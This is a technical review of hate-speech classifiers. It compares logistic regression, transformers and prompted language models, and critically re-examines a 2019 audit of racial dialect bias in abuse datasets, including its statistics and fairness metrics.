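In three of the eight rows, the bag-of-words model scores above 0.86 and trails by about 0.04. That difference may be the best estimate of the gap on datasets where abuse is common and often explicit. The combined dataset is easy because the researchers counted offensive tweets as hateful, and many of those probably contain an obvious swear word or slur.

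The transformer's advantage may grow with more data. RoBERTa beat logistic regression by eight points in accuracy on the collection of 267,388 posts, and by under four on the combined dataset of 48,049. The two collections also differ in content, so size may not be the only reason.

The last row tests generalisation. Most of the Polish training texts were statements, while the test texts were 520 requests written to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Both models' scores fell by about half, and the transformer's was only 0.034 higher. That difference is uncertain because one of the five categories has only a handful of positive examples but counts for a fifth of the macro F1.

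### Language models that are only prompted

A developer can also describe the task to a large language model in a prompt instead of training it on labelled posts. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, tested this with GPT5-mini on 17 tasks related to hate speech. It averaged 55.3 out of 100. A much smaller open model they fine-tuned on 36 datasets averaged 70.3, and the best published result for each task averaged 68.5.

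The prompted model did nearly as well as the fine-tuned model on broad questions. In one task that asked whether a tweet was offensive, it scored 89.7 against 92.8. It fell furthest behind on some tasks with finer distinctions, scoring 35.0 against 80.0 on one of them. Fine-tuning teaches a model how a particular group of annotators applied the labels, and a prompt conveys only part of this. A prompted model loses points whenever it disagrees with the annotators, even when they were wrong.

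The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that a few examples in the prompt can close the gap between large language models and fine-tuned models. Results for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, only partly support this. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), examples raised the F1 of Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 from 59% to 79%, but a small fine-tuned model reached about 86%. Newer language models may do better.

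Edman and colleagues did not include a bag-of-words model, so their study does not show whether logistic regression would beat a prompted model on the same tasks. Logistic regression needs labelled posts for training, and with enough of them it might do better, because it also learns the annotators' habits.

Prompting a language model is also slower than running a linear classifier. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) put the time for a language model reached over the internet at 700 to 1,100 milliseconds per message. Their linear classifiers took under 10 milliseconds, even though they used sentence embeddings, which take longer to compute than word counts.

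### Where logistic regression falls behind

The simple model can miss abuse that contains no abusive words. In the Fox News comments, only the neural network caught a remark that black people love being victims, in which no single word is hateful. Logistic regression did better on odd spellings, such as "femanazis", because it used character n-grams. Implicit hate was hard for all six models that Nge and colleagues tested on the tweets by extremist groups, and none reached a macro F1 of 0.5 with standard training.

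The simple model also handles combinations of words, including negation, poorly. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from outside abuse detection. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared logistic regression with fine-tuned language models on 22 datasets about topics and sentiment. Logistic regression scored 89.4 at sorting newsgroup messages by topic, close to the best language model's 90.4. At telling whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, it scored 79.1, while the best language model scored 96.5.

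Topics often have their own vocabulary, while sentiment can depend heavily on combinations of words, such as "not good" and "not bad". Negation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The review sentences are short, so each contains few words that a bag-of-words model has learned from its training data, while pretrained models have learned many more words from other texts. The comparison may also be a little unfair to logistic regression, because Cunha and colleagues tried only fairly strong penalties, with *C* at most 1, while Gaydhani and colleagues got their best results with *C* = 100, a much weaker penalty.

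The bag-of-words model falls furthest behind transformer-based models when the abusive class is rare. Only 11% of the Stormfront sentences are hateful, so a model that labeled every sentence harmless would have an accuracy of 0.891. The bag-of-words model did only slightly better, at 0.897, while the best transformer-based model reached 0.932. With few hateful examples, many words that signal hate appear too rarely to get a reliable weight. A pretrained model already has information about how those words relate to others.

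However, part of the gap may come from the decision threshold. The Impermium scores imply that logistic regression found only about 44% of the insults but that about 81% of its flags were correct. A lower threshold would have found more insults and might have raised the F1.

The Stormfront results support the same conclusion. Nge and colleagues also report AUC, a threshold-independent measure of how likely a model is to score a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. The bag-of-words model had an AUC of 0.819, within the pretrained models' range of 0.794 to 0.924. It ranked the sentences reasonably well, even though its yes-or-no decisions were poor.

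Hateful tweets, the rare class in the Founta data, were hard for every model to detect. The best logistic regression found 18% of them, and the recurrent network with the best overall score found 21%. The same two models found 85% and 93% of the tweets labelled abusive, a class almost five times as large.

### Why test scores are often too high

When researchers split a dataset at random, posts by the same author or about the same event can end up in both the training and test sets. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, nine users wrote all the racist tweets, so a model can score well by learning those users' favourite phrases and topics, but may then fail on racist tweets by anyone else. Sexist tweets about *My Kitchen Rules* create a similar shortcut, because the show's hashtag appears in both sets.

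Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found in *Hate Speech Detection Is Not as Easy as You May Think* that two leading neural systems owed part of their high scores to testing errors. One team had used the test tweets when computing its features. The other had copied tweets from the rare classes before splitting the data, so some test tweets were copies of training tweets. Scores also fell when Arango and colleagues kept each author's tweets entirely in either the training set or the test set.

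Gröndahl and colleagues had already tried to replicate one of these systems, an LSTM with decision trees added. They could not reproduce the large gain reported for adding the trees with the published code, and they got a better score from the LSTM alone.

Copied text may still distort results. Nge and colleagues report that their bag-of-words model reached 98.2% accuracy on Stormfront after they added altered versions of training posts, far above any model trained without them. They meant to alter only training posts, but they also used cross-validation for this model. If versions of the same post fell into different folds, the model was tested on near-copies of posts it was trained on.

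A test on a different dataset avoids these shortcuts, and larger models seem to do better on such tests. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), performance on unfamiliar datasets rose with model size. But another research dataset may still differ from the posts on a platform, because its creators probably also collected posts by searching for abuse.

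*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) therefore tested classifiers on 540,000 tweets representing a single day on Twitter. On average across eight languages, only 0.29% were hateful. No classifier combined high precision with high recall at any threshold, and GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging many others. The best of the trained classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets for human review, since about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores. Many of the false alarms were the kind that the 2018 replication had found. Among tweets in the top 0.5% of scores, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

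## The 2019 audit of five datasets and how it measured disparity

These accuracy scores don't measure how a classifier treats different dialects, so Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ran their five classifiers, one per dataset, on two large groups of tweets from outside the datasets. One group came from users whose language resembles AAE and the other from users whose language resembles SAE. In almost every comparison, the classifiers flagged tweets from the AAE group more often. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites this result as evidence of systematic racial bias in all five datasets.

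### Finding tweets in African-American English

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor collected the tweets for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) and inferred dialect partly from where people tweeted. They took public tweets from 2013 that included a location and looked up the census block group each came from, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the census percentages of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents across the user's tweets. To focus on casual conversation, they left out retweets, tweets with links and users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

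Location is only a rough guide to how someone writes, so their model also uses the words. It has four vocabularies, one for each demographic group, and each vocabulary gives every word a probability. The model assumes that each word in a tweet comes from one of the four, and that the mix tends to resemble the population where the author tweets. Training assigns every word to a vocabulary and then revises the assignments again and again. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the chance of assigning a word *w* to vocabulary *k* is proportional to

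P(*w* | *k*) × (*N*ₖ + 10π*ₖ*) / (*N* + 10)

where P(*w* | *k*) is the word's current probability in that vocabulary, *N* is the number of other words in the tweet, *N*ₖ is how many of those belong to vocabulary *k*, and π*ₖ* is group *k*'s share of the local population.

Suppose the area is 60% black and five of a tweet's eight other words currently belong to the black-associated vocabulary. The second factor is then (5 + 6) / (8 + 10), or 0.61. The area counts as much as ten words, about the length of a typical tweet, so location and language have similar influence. A distinctive word can still outweigh the location. "Talmbout", a spelling of "talking about", was about 810 times as likely in the black-associated vocabulary as in the others.

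After training, a tweet's dialect score is the share of its words that belong to the black-associated vocabulary. Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely in the black-associated vocabulary as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as likely. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as frequent among users who scored high for the black-associated vocabulary as among those who scored high for the white-associated one. The score therefore reflects AAE, although it reflects other things too.

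Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber kept users whose tweets had an average score of at least 0.80 for the black-associated vocabulary and at most 0.10 for the Hispanic- and Asian-associated vocabularies combined. They applied the same rule to the white-associated vocabulary. This gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. The names come from *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), in which Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated to call such collections "AAE" and "SAE" because the model only finds language that correlates with demographics.

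The 0.80 cut-off also comes from Blodgett and O'Connor, but they applied it to single tweets. The audit applies it to a user's average, so a tweet can count as black-aligned without containing any AAE, as "Good morning" would if its author usually writes in the dialect. The audit also leaves out people who often switch between AAE and SAE.

Blodgett and colleagues found that three typical AAE constructions were most frequent in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 and became rarer above that, so a higher score does not always mean more AAE grammar. They suggested this may be because high-scoring tweets are shorter. Tweets in the top tenth of the scale averaged 7.1 words, against 9.4 across the whole scale.

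The audit did not match tweets by length, which could affect its results because length normalisation gives a swear word a larger value in a short tweet than in a long one. Blodgett and O'Connor faced a similar problem when they tested whether software recognised tweets as English, so they compared tweets of similar length. Among tweets of up to five words, Twitter's own system did 19.7 percentage points worse on black-aligned tweets than on white-aligned ones, but among tweets of more than 15 words it did slightly better on the black-aligned ones.

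### Flag rates for all tweets

Experiment 1 sampled 1,000 random tweets from each group and measured the share that a classifier put in each class. It repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the shares. The ratio *R*, introduced above, is the black-aligned average divided by the white-aligned one, calculated here separately for each class. The table also gives each classifier's F1 on held-out tweets from its own dataset.

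| Training data | Class | F1 | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.76 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 0.71 | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | racism | 0.65 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Waseem | sexism | 0.67 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem | racism and sexism | 0.59 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | hate speech | 0.40 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
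| Davidson | offensive | 0.92 | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 0.26 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | hateful | 0.37 | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | abusive | 0.88 | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | spam | 0.58 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The Davidson classifier has the largest ratios, and the Founta classifier flags the most tweets overall. Only the racism class in the Waseem and Hovy data has a higher rate for white-aligned tweets, but the classifier rarely assigned that label. The authors attribute this to the training data, where most of the racist tweets are anti-Muslim. Across both Waseem datasets, the "-er" form of the n-word appears in four tweets and the "-a" form in ten.

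Some of the classifiers are poor. On held-out tweets, the Davidson model had a precision of 0.32 for hate speech, so about two-thirds of its hate speech labels were wrong. The Founta model's precision for hateful tweets was almost the same, and the Golbeck model found only 19% of the harassment. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber argue that these differences in performance should not affect their results, because they compare two groups of tweets within each classifier. This is reasonable for measuring disparity, since even an inaccurate classifier can flag one group more often. But the hate speech rates mostly measure how often the classifiers wrongly flag each group's tweets, so they are a poor guide to how much hate speech either group contains.

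### Flag rates for tweets with the same keyword

The gaps could arise simply because the two groups use certain words at different rates. The "-a" form of the n-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b\*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Experiment 2 therefore compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, using samples of 100. The plan also included the "-er" form of the n-word, but only 61 black-aligned tweets contained it.

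| Training data | Class | N-word ("-a"), black-aligned | N-word ("-a"), white-aligned | "B\*tch", black-aligned | "B\*tch", white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 14.7% | 10.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| Waseem | sexism | 4.0% | 2.6% | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Davidson | hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Davidson | offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Golbeck | harassment | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
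| Founta | hateful | 91.2% | 93.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Founta | abusive | 8.6% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

Most of the ratios shrink, and some reverse. The main exception is the Founta classifier, which labelled black-aligned tweets containing "b\*tch" as hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets containing it.

However, the Davidson and Founta classifiers flagged nearly every tweet containing either keyword, whichever group it came from, so the remaining differences are in which label they chose. The 2.7 ratio would barely change what a platform removed if it removed both hateful and abusive posts, but it would matter a great deal if the platform suspended users only for hateful posts.

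The reversal for hate speech in the Davidson data matches the labels in its training set. According to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), annotators labelled 4% of the AAE tweets in that dataset and 6% of the SAE tweets as hate speech. All of those tweets contain a term from Hatebase, so they are more like the tweets in Experiment 2 than those in Experiment 1. If Hatebase terms are more common in AAE, a classifier can therefore flag AAE more often even when its training data has a lower rate of hate labels for AAE.

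The two keywords explain only part of the gap in Experiment 1. The Davidson classifier labelled 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech or offensive, against 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either keyword, the higher frequency of those words in black-aligned tweets would account for at most about a quarter of the difference. The paper suggests that other keywords explain some of the rest, but also that classifiers have probably learned to associate harmless features of AAE with abuse.

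### The significance tests

The audit reports very large *t* values, up to 243, because the authors misused the bootstrap. This method draws repeated samples from the data and uses the spread of the resulting estimates as the standard error. The authors instead put the 1,000 bootstrapped shares from each group into a *t*-test, as if each were an independent observation. A *t*-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of observations grows. With 1,000 shares per group, the standard error is √1000, or about 32, times smaller than for a single pair of samples, which makes *t* about 32 times larger.

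The Golbeck data show how much this matters. The classifier flagged 3.2% and 2.3% of the tweets. In samples of 1,000 tweets, those shares have standard errors of

√(0.032 × 0.968 / 1000) = 0.0056

√(0.023 × 0.977 / 1000) = 0.0047

The standard error of the difference is √(0.0056² + 0.0047²), or 0.0073. Dividing the observed difference of 0.009 by this gives a *z* value of about 1.2, which is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, whereas the paper reports *t* = 39.5.

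Drawing 10,000 samples instead of 1,000 would have raised that to about 125 without any new tweets. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* avoids significance tests on simulation results because enough runs can make even a very small effect significant.

Even so, the disparities in Experiment 1 are very unlikely to be accidents of sampling, because the full groups contain far more than 1,000 tweets. The million draws from the black-aligned group would have covered about 660,000 different tweets, so the average rates are precise. If the classifier trained on the Golbeck data flagged tweets at these rates across the full groups of 1.1 million and 14.5 million, an ordinary significance test would give a *z* of about 52.

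That figure is too high as well, because it treats tweets by the same user as independent. Users in the full collection wrote about 21 tweets on average. If each user's tweets counted as a single observation, *z* would fall to about 11, which is still far above the threshold.

The results of Experiment 2 are less secure. Only about 25,000 black-aligned and 22,000 white-aligned tweets contain the "-a" form of the n-word. The Golbeck classifier flagged 8.5% of these black-aligned tweets and 7.8% of the white-aligned ones, with a reported *t* of 6.0. A standard two-proportion test on all these tweets gives a *z* of about 2.8, and allowing for several tweets per user could bring it below 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

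### Rates that equal one tweet per sample

Many of the smallest rates in the audit look like artefacts because they are close to the rate for one tweet per sample, which is 0.1% in Experiment 1 and 1% in Experiment 2. The Waseem classifier's racism rate in Experiment 1 is 0.1% for both groups. In Experiment 2, all sixteen rates for racism, racism and sexism combined, and spam lie between 1.0% and 1.2%. If the classifiers rarely used these labels, many samples would contain no tweets with them, and some average rates should be well below one tweet per sample.

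Some of the rates also add up to more than 100%, although each tweet gets only one label. For black-aligned tweets with "b\*tch", the Founta classifier's rates are 7.4% hateful, 92.5% abusive and 1.0% spam, a total of 100.9% before counting the tweets it labelled normal.

A likely explanation is that the audit's program recorded a missing value instead of a zero when a sample contained no tweets of a class, and left that sample out of the average. The lowest possible average would then be one tweet per sample. This is an inference from the published numbers, but it fits them well. For black-aligned tweets containing "b\*tch", the Davidson classifier's reported rates are 1.7% hate speech and 98.8% offensive, which add up to 100.5%. Restoring the zeros would lower the hate speech rate to about 1.2% and the total to just under 100%.

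If this explanation is right, the error pulls ratios for rare classes towards 1. The corrected hate speech rate for white-aligned tweets would be about 0.8%, so the ratio would be about 1.4 instead of the reported 1.15. The ratios for racism and for Founta spam in Experiment 2 are therefore almost meaningless. The main results of Experiment 1 are unaffected, because a sample of 1,000 tweets would almost always contain at least one from a class with a rate of 2% or more.

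### Whether the disparity is a bias

The audit shows that most of the classifiers flag black-aligned tweets more often, but it can't determine how much of this is bias because it lacks reliable labels for abuse and race.

The dialect model may exaggerate the disparity, because it relies on some of the same words as the abuse classifiers. Blodgett and colleagues found the spellings "axx" and "bxtch" among the words most strongly associated with black neighbourhoods. If two people live in the same area and only one swears in this way, the model gives that person a higher score and so a better chance of passing the 0.80 cut-off. The black-aligned group may therefore contain more swearing than the tweets of black users in general. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber acknowledge that this could have contributed to their results.

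Swear words strongly affect which tweets are flagged. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced them with milder words in about 6,000 tweets with high AAE scores. A transformer trained on the Davidson data labelled 96% of the original tweets offensive, but only 64% of the edited ones. With the Founta data, the share labelled hateful fell from 28% to 5.5%.

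Some of the remaining flags reflect swear words the method missed rather than other features of AAE. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect but found that its size depended heavily on the choice of replacement words.

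More swearing does not necessarily mean more abuse. One tweet in the study by Harris and colleagues affectionately calls someone "my [n-word, in its '-a' form] bruh", and the Davidson model labelled it hate speech.

A real difference in abuse is also unlikely to explain the largest gaps. The Founta classifier labelled 17.8% of black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets abusive. Suppose at most 3% of the tweets in each group are abusive, the upper end of Founta and colleagues' estimate for Twitter. Even if the classifier caught every abusive black-aligned tweet, it would still have flagged about 15% of the harmless ones, compared with no more than about 8% of harmless white-aligned tweets. These false positive rates could be equal only if more than 10% of black-aligned tweets were abusive, which is plausible only under a definition broad enough to include much ordinary swearing.

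The same argument does not work for the Golbeck data, where the gap of 0.9 points could easily reflect a real difference in harassment.

The training labels cannot settle the question either. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* reports that annotators of the Founta dataset labelled 84% of the AAE tweets abusive or hateful, but only 26% of the SAE tweets. If these labels are correct, the classifier's disparity reflects a real difference. But the annotators may have misread AAE, which is one of the biases suspected in the audit.

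The collection lacks information about its writers' race, and Harris and colleagues point out that some of them may be non-black users who imitate AAE, often incorrectly. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, also warn that the dialect model may have learned the same negative word associations as abuse classifiers. They recommend using dialect labels from people, or methods that don't need dialect labels.

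The 2019 audit also describes a study that seems to contradict its findings. Researchers in that study judged users' race from their Twitter profiles and trained a model to predict race from the text of tweets. In that data, "b\*tch" and the "-a" form of the n-word predicted white users. The two results may be compatible, because the study used tweets from abuse datasets. If those datasets were built by searching for abuse, they could contain an unusually large number of hostile uses of these words by white people.

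Other evidence suggests that the disparity does not depend on the dialect model. Garg and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the Davidson or Founta data also flagged more tweets by people who had identified as black in a survey. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested widely used scoring tools on material that included transcripts of spoken interviews, and found that most were biased against AAE expressions.

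Researchers can also measure dialect by counting documented features of AAE in a text, as *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) does. This avoids using neighbourhoods as evidence. But it misses expressions that linguists have not described, and the software that detects grammatical features may work less well on AAE.

### Other ways to measure disparity

The ratio of flag rates is often called the disparate impact ratio, a term from discrimination law. Calculating it doesn't require abuse labels, so the audit could use it. But the ratio alone doesn't show how many people are affected. The Golbeck ratio of 1.4 corresponds to nine extra flags per 1,000 tweets, while the Founta ratio of 2.2 for abusive tweets corresponds to 98. Researchers can also report the difference in percentage points.

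The *false positive gap* is the difference between two groups' false positive rates. It is closer to the definition of bias used here because it leaves out posts that deserve a flag, but it requires reliable abuse labels. Some studies instead report the *false positive equality difference*, which adds up the distances between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. With two groups, this equals the false positive gap.

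Both the ratio and the gap depend on the decision threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed several measures that don't depend on it. One of them, *subgroup AUC*, is the AUC described earlier, calculated from one group's posts alone. A value of 1 means that every abusive post in the group scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

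These measures can disagree, as an invented example with ten posts in each dialect shows. The classifier flags posts that score above 0.5.

| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmless posts | six at 0.2, two at 0.6 | six at 0.2 |
| Scores of abusive posts | two at 0.9 | two at 0.55, two at 0.9 |
| Posts flagged | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 8, or 25% | 0 of 6, or 0% |
| Subgroup AUC | 1 | 1 |

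The false positive gap is 25 percentage points, because half of the AAE flags are mistakes and none of the SAE flags are. The disparate impact ratio is still 1, which suggests equal treatment, because the additional real abuse in the SAE group offsets the false flags in AAE. Subgroup AUC is also perfect for both dialects. The ratio can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none, as in the earlier example where a ratio of 2 reflected a real difference in abuse.

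Subgroup AUC misses the problem because it never compares the dialects with each other. Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure, *background positive subgroup negative AUC*, that compares harmless posts from one group with abusive posts from the rest of the data. The example has 32 pairs of a harmless AAE post and an abusive SAE post. The harmless post scores higher in four of them, so the value is 28/32, or 0.875. No single threshold therefore works for both dialects. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the two false flags in AAE, but the classifier would then miss two of the four abusive SAE posts.

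If one dialect's scores are only slightly higher, all these AUC measures can still equal 1. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues suggest the *average equality gap*. For harmless posts, this is the distance between one half and the probability that a random post from one group scores higher than a random post from the other. In the example, a harmless AAE post scores higher than a harmless SAE post with probability 0.625, counting ties as half, so the gap is 0.125.

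Some studies compare average scores. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored AAE text 1.8 times as high on average as SAE text. A ratio like this does not show how many posts a platform would flag. For example, averages of 0.09 and 0.05 have a ratio of 1.8, but the posts in both groups might all fall below a threshold of 0.5. Ghimire emphasises that the harm depends on where people set the threshold.

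Measures that use abuse labels are reliable only if those labels are accurate. If annotators had wrongly marked the two AAE posts at 0.6 as abusive, the false positive gap in the example would be zero and all the AUC values would be 1, even though the classifier would still flag the same two harmless posts.

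## How patterns in the training data become word weights

In a trained logistic regression, an equation links each word's weight to the labels on the posts containing that word. As a result, annotators' mistakes and oddities in how researchers collected the posts can give a harmless word a weight that raises a post's abuse score. Several teams have looked for such patterns in the abuse datasets, and some have changed the data while keeping the same model to see whether the bias shrinks.

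### The condition at the optimum

Training minimises the loss given earlier:

−Σ [*y* ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + α Σ *w*²

Take one feature, with weight *w* and a value *x* in each post. For a single post, the slope of the first part of the loss with respect to the score *z* is *p* − *y*. Raising *w* by a small amount raises *z* by *x* times that amount, so the slope with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*x*. The penalty adds 2α*w*. At the minimum the total slope is zero:

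Σ (*p* − *y*)*x* + 2α*w* = 0

Rearranging gives

*w* = (1 / 2α) × Σ *x*(*y* − *p*)

Each penalised weight therefore equals a constant times a sum over the training posts. Each post contributes the feature's value times the label minus the predicted probability *p*. The fitted weights must satisfy this equation, but it doesn't give them directly, because *p* depends on all the weights. A word keeps a positive weight only if the fitted model still underestimates, on balance, how often annotators labelled posts containing it as abusive.

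Without a penalty, α is zero, so the sum must be zero too. Suppose *x* is 1 if a post contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Then the model's average predicted probability for posts containing the word equals the share of those posts that annotators labelled abusive, whatever else the posts contain. If that share is 40%, the average is exactly 40%. With TF-IDF values, both the average and the share are weighted by the word's value in each post. In a softmax model, the same condition holds for each class.

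The condition uses the annotators' labels whether or not they are correct, so the model fits wrong labels as readily as right ones. It also covers only the training posts. If people on the platform use a word differently from people in the sample, the model's average prediction for that word will be wrong on the platform.

No feature records whether a post is in AAE, so the average predicted probability for AAE posts may not match the share of them labelled abusive. If many words typical of the dialect have positive weights, posts in the dialect will tend to score higher.

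### A harmless word with a positive weight

In an invented example, a model trains on 220 posts and has two features, which record whether a post contains "damn" and whether it contains "finna", an AAE word for "about to". "Finna" has no connection with abuse in this example, but annotators wrongly labelled 16 harmless posts containing it as abusive.

| Words in the post | Posts | Really abusive | Labelled abusive | Labelled rate |
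|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| "finna" only | 40 | 4 | 10 | 25% |
| "damn" only | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| both | 40 | 20 | 30 | 75% |

Without a penalty, the model matches all four labelled rates with an intercept of −2.20, a weight of 2.20 for "damn" and a weight of 1.10 for "finna". The average probability over the 80 posts with "finna" is 0.5, which meets the condition because annotators labelled 40 of them abusive. A new post that contains "finna" but not "damn" gets a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for a post with neither word. A decision threshold can turn a difference like this into a larger difference in how often posts are flagged.

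A penalty reduces the effect but does not remove it. With α = 1, the weight of "finna" falls to 0.90. The predicted probabilities of the 80 posts now add up to 38.2, which is 1.8 less than the 40 abusive labels, and the weight is half of that difference.

If the 16 labels are corrected and the model is retrained without a penalty, the weight of "finna" becomes exactly zero. With the penalty, it falls to 0.07. It stays above zero because the penalty reduces the weight of "damn", which occurs in half of the "finna" posts, and the model partly compensates by giving "finna" a small positive weight.

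### Patterns that come from collecting the posts

A harmless word can also gain a positive weight when every label is correct, if the abusive posts in the sample happen to contain it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) reports that the words that most strongly indicated abuse in the Waseem and Hovy dataset were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the collected tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and those tweets were often sexist.

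Wiegand and his co-authors trained FastText, a classifier that also adds up a contribution from each word, on this dataset. They then ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive. The association between football and abuse existed in the training data but not on Twitter as a whole.

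It also inflated the test scores. Removing 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The few prolific users inflate the scores further, since one of them wrote 99% of the racist tweets.

The Davidson dataset is the important case for dialect. Its creators collected tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase. Some terms common in African American English (AAE) turned up on Twitter much more often than the rest of the list, so the dataset contains a disproportionate amount of AAE, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber point out. This alone would not produce a bias, because a word's weight depends on how often annotators labelled posts containing it abusive, not on the number of those posts. But every AAE tweet in the dataset contains a listed term, so dialect words appear next to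 swear words and slurs, and hardly ever in the ordinary conversation where most people use them.

Keyword searches also bring in a lot of harmless swearing. *Hidden behind the obvious* finds that these searches raise the share of offensive posts in a dataset but lower the share of offensive posts that are abusive. The labels then depend heavily on how annotators treat swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

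Mostly random sampling, as in the Founta dataset, avoids the football problem. Nearly all of the ten words that most strongly indicate abuse in that dataset are swear words or insults. But the ten also include the "-a" form of the n-word, singular and plural, so random sampling did not remove the association with dialect.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, questioned how much of the difference between datasets comes from sampling. The datasets that Wiegand and his co-authors compared came from different websites, so Razo and Kübler drew random and topic-based samples from the same collection. On Wikipedia comments, their classifier's F1 for abuse was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. On comments from the platform Civil Comments, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling lowered F1 on both websites, but the choice of website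 had a larger effect. Neither team measured the effect on dialect.

### Patterns in the labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of how annotators label AAE. It uses Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to estimate the probability that each tweet is in AAE, then correlates those probabilities with the annotators' labels. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

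| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 0.420 |
| Davidson | hate speech | −0.057 |
| Davidson | neither | −0.414 |
| Founta | abusive | 0.355 |
| Founta | hateful | 0.141 |
| Founta | normal | −0.307 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 0.168 |
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | −0.117 |

To find out whether single words were responsible for the correlations, the team took each word in the vocabulary in turn, left out all tweets containing it, and recalculated the correlations. Almost all of them persisted. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, where the correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word were left out.

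They also trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on single words, a model close to the audit's. The singular and plural "-a" forms had the largest weights for "hateful" in the Founta data. In the Davidson data, the strongest words for hate speech were slurs, while "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" had negative weights. These three are in Hatebase but usually have harmless meanings, so the searches brought in many harmless tweets containing them.

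Two other teams examined the Founta labels without training an abuse classifier. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) inferred the race, gender and political party associated with the language of each tweet. Tweets with African American language features were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive", and those with features of African American men's language were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful". Both patterns remained when the team controlled for party. The result for men is less certain because the models that inferred gender and party were right only about 70% of the time, and Kim and colleagues warn that these errors could account for an effect of that size.

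Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, used a topic model to study what the tweets were about. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text comes from each group. They fitted a model with 30 topics to about 75,000 tweets and examined how the topics related to the labels and to the probability of AAE. Most topics had little connection with either.

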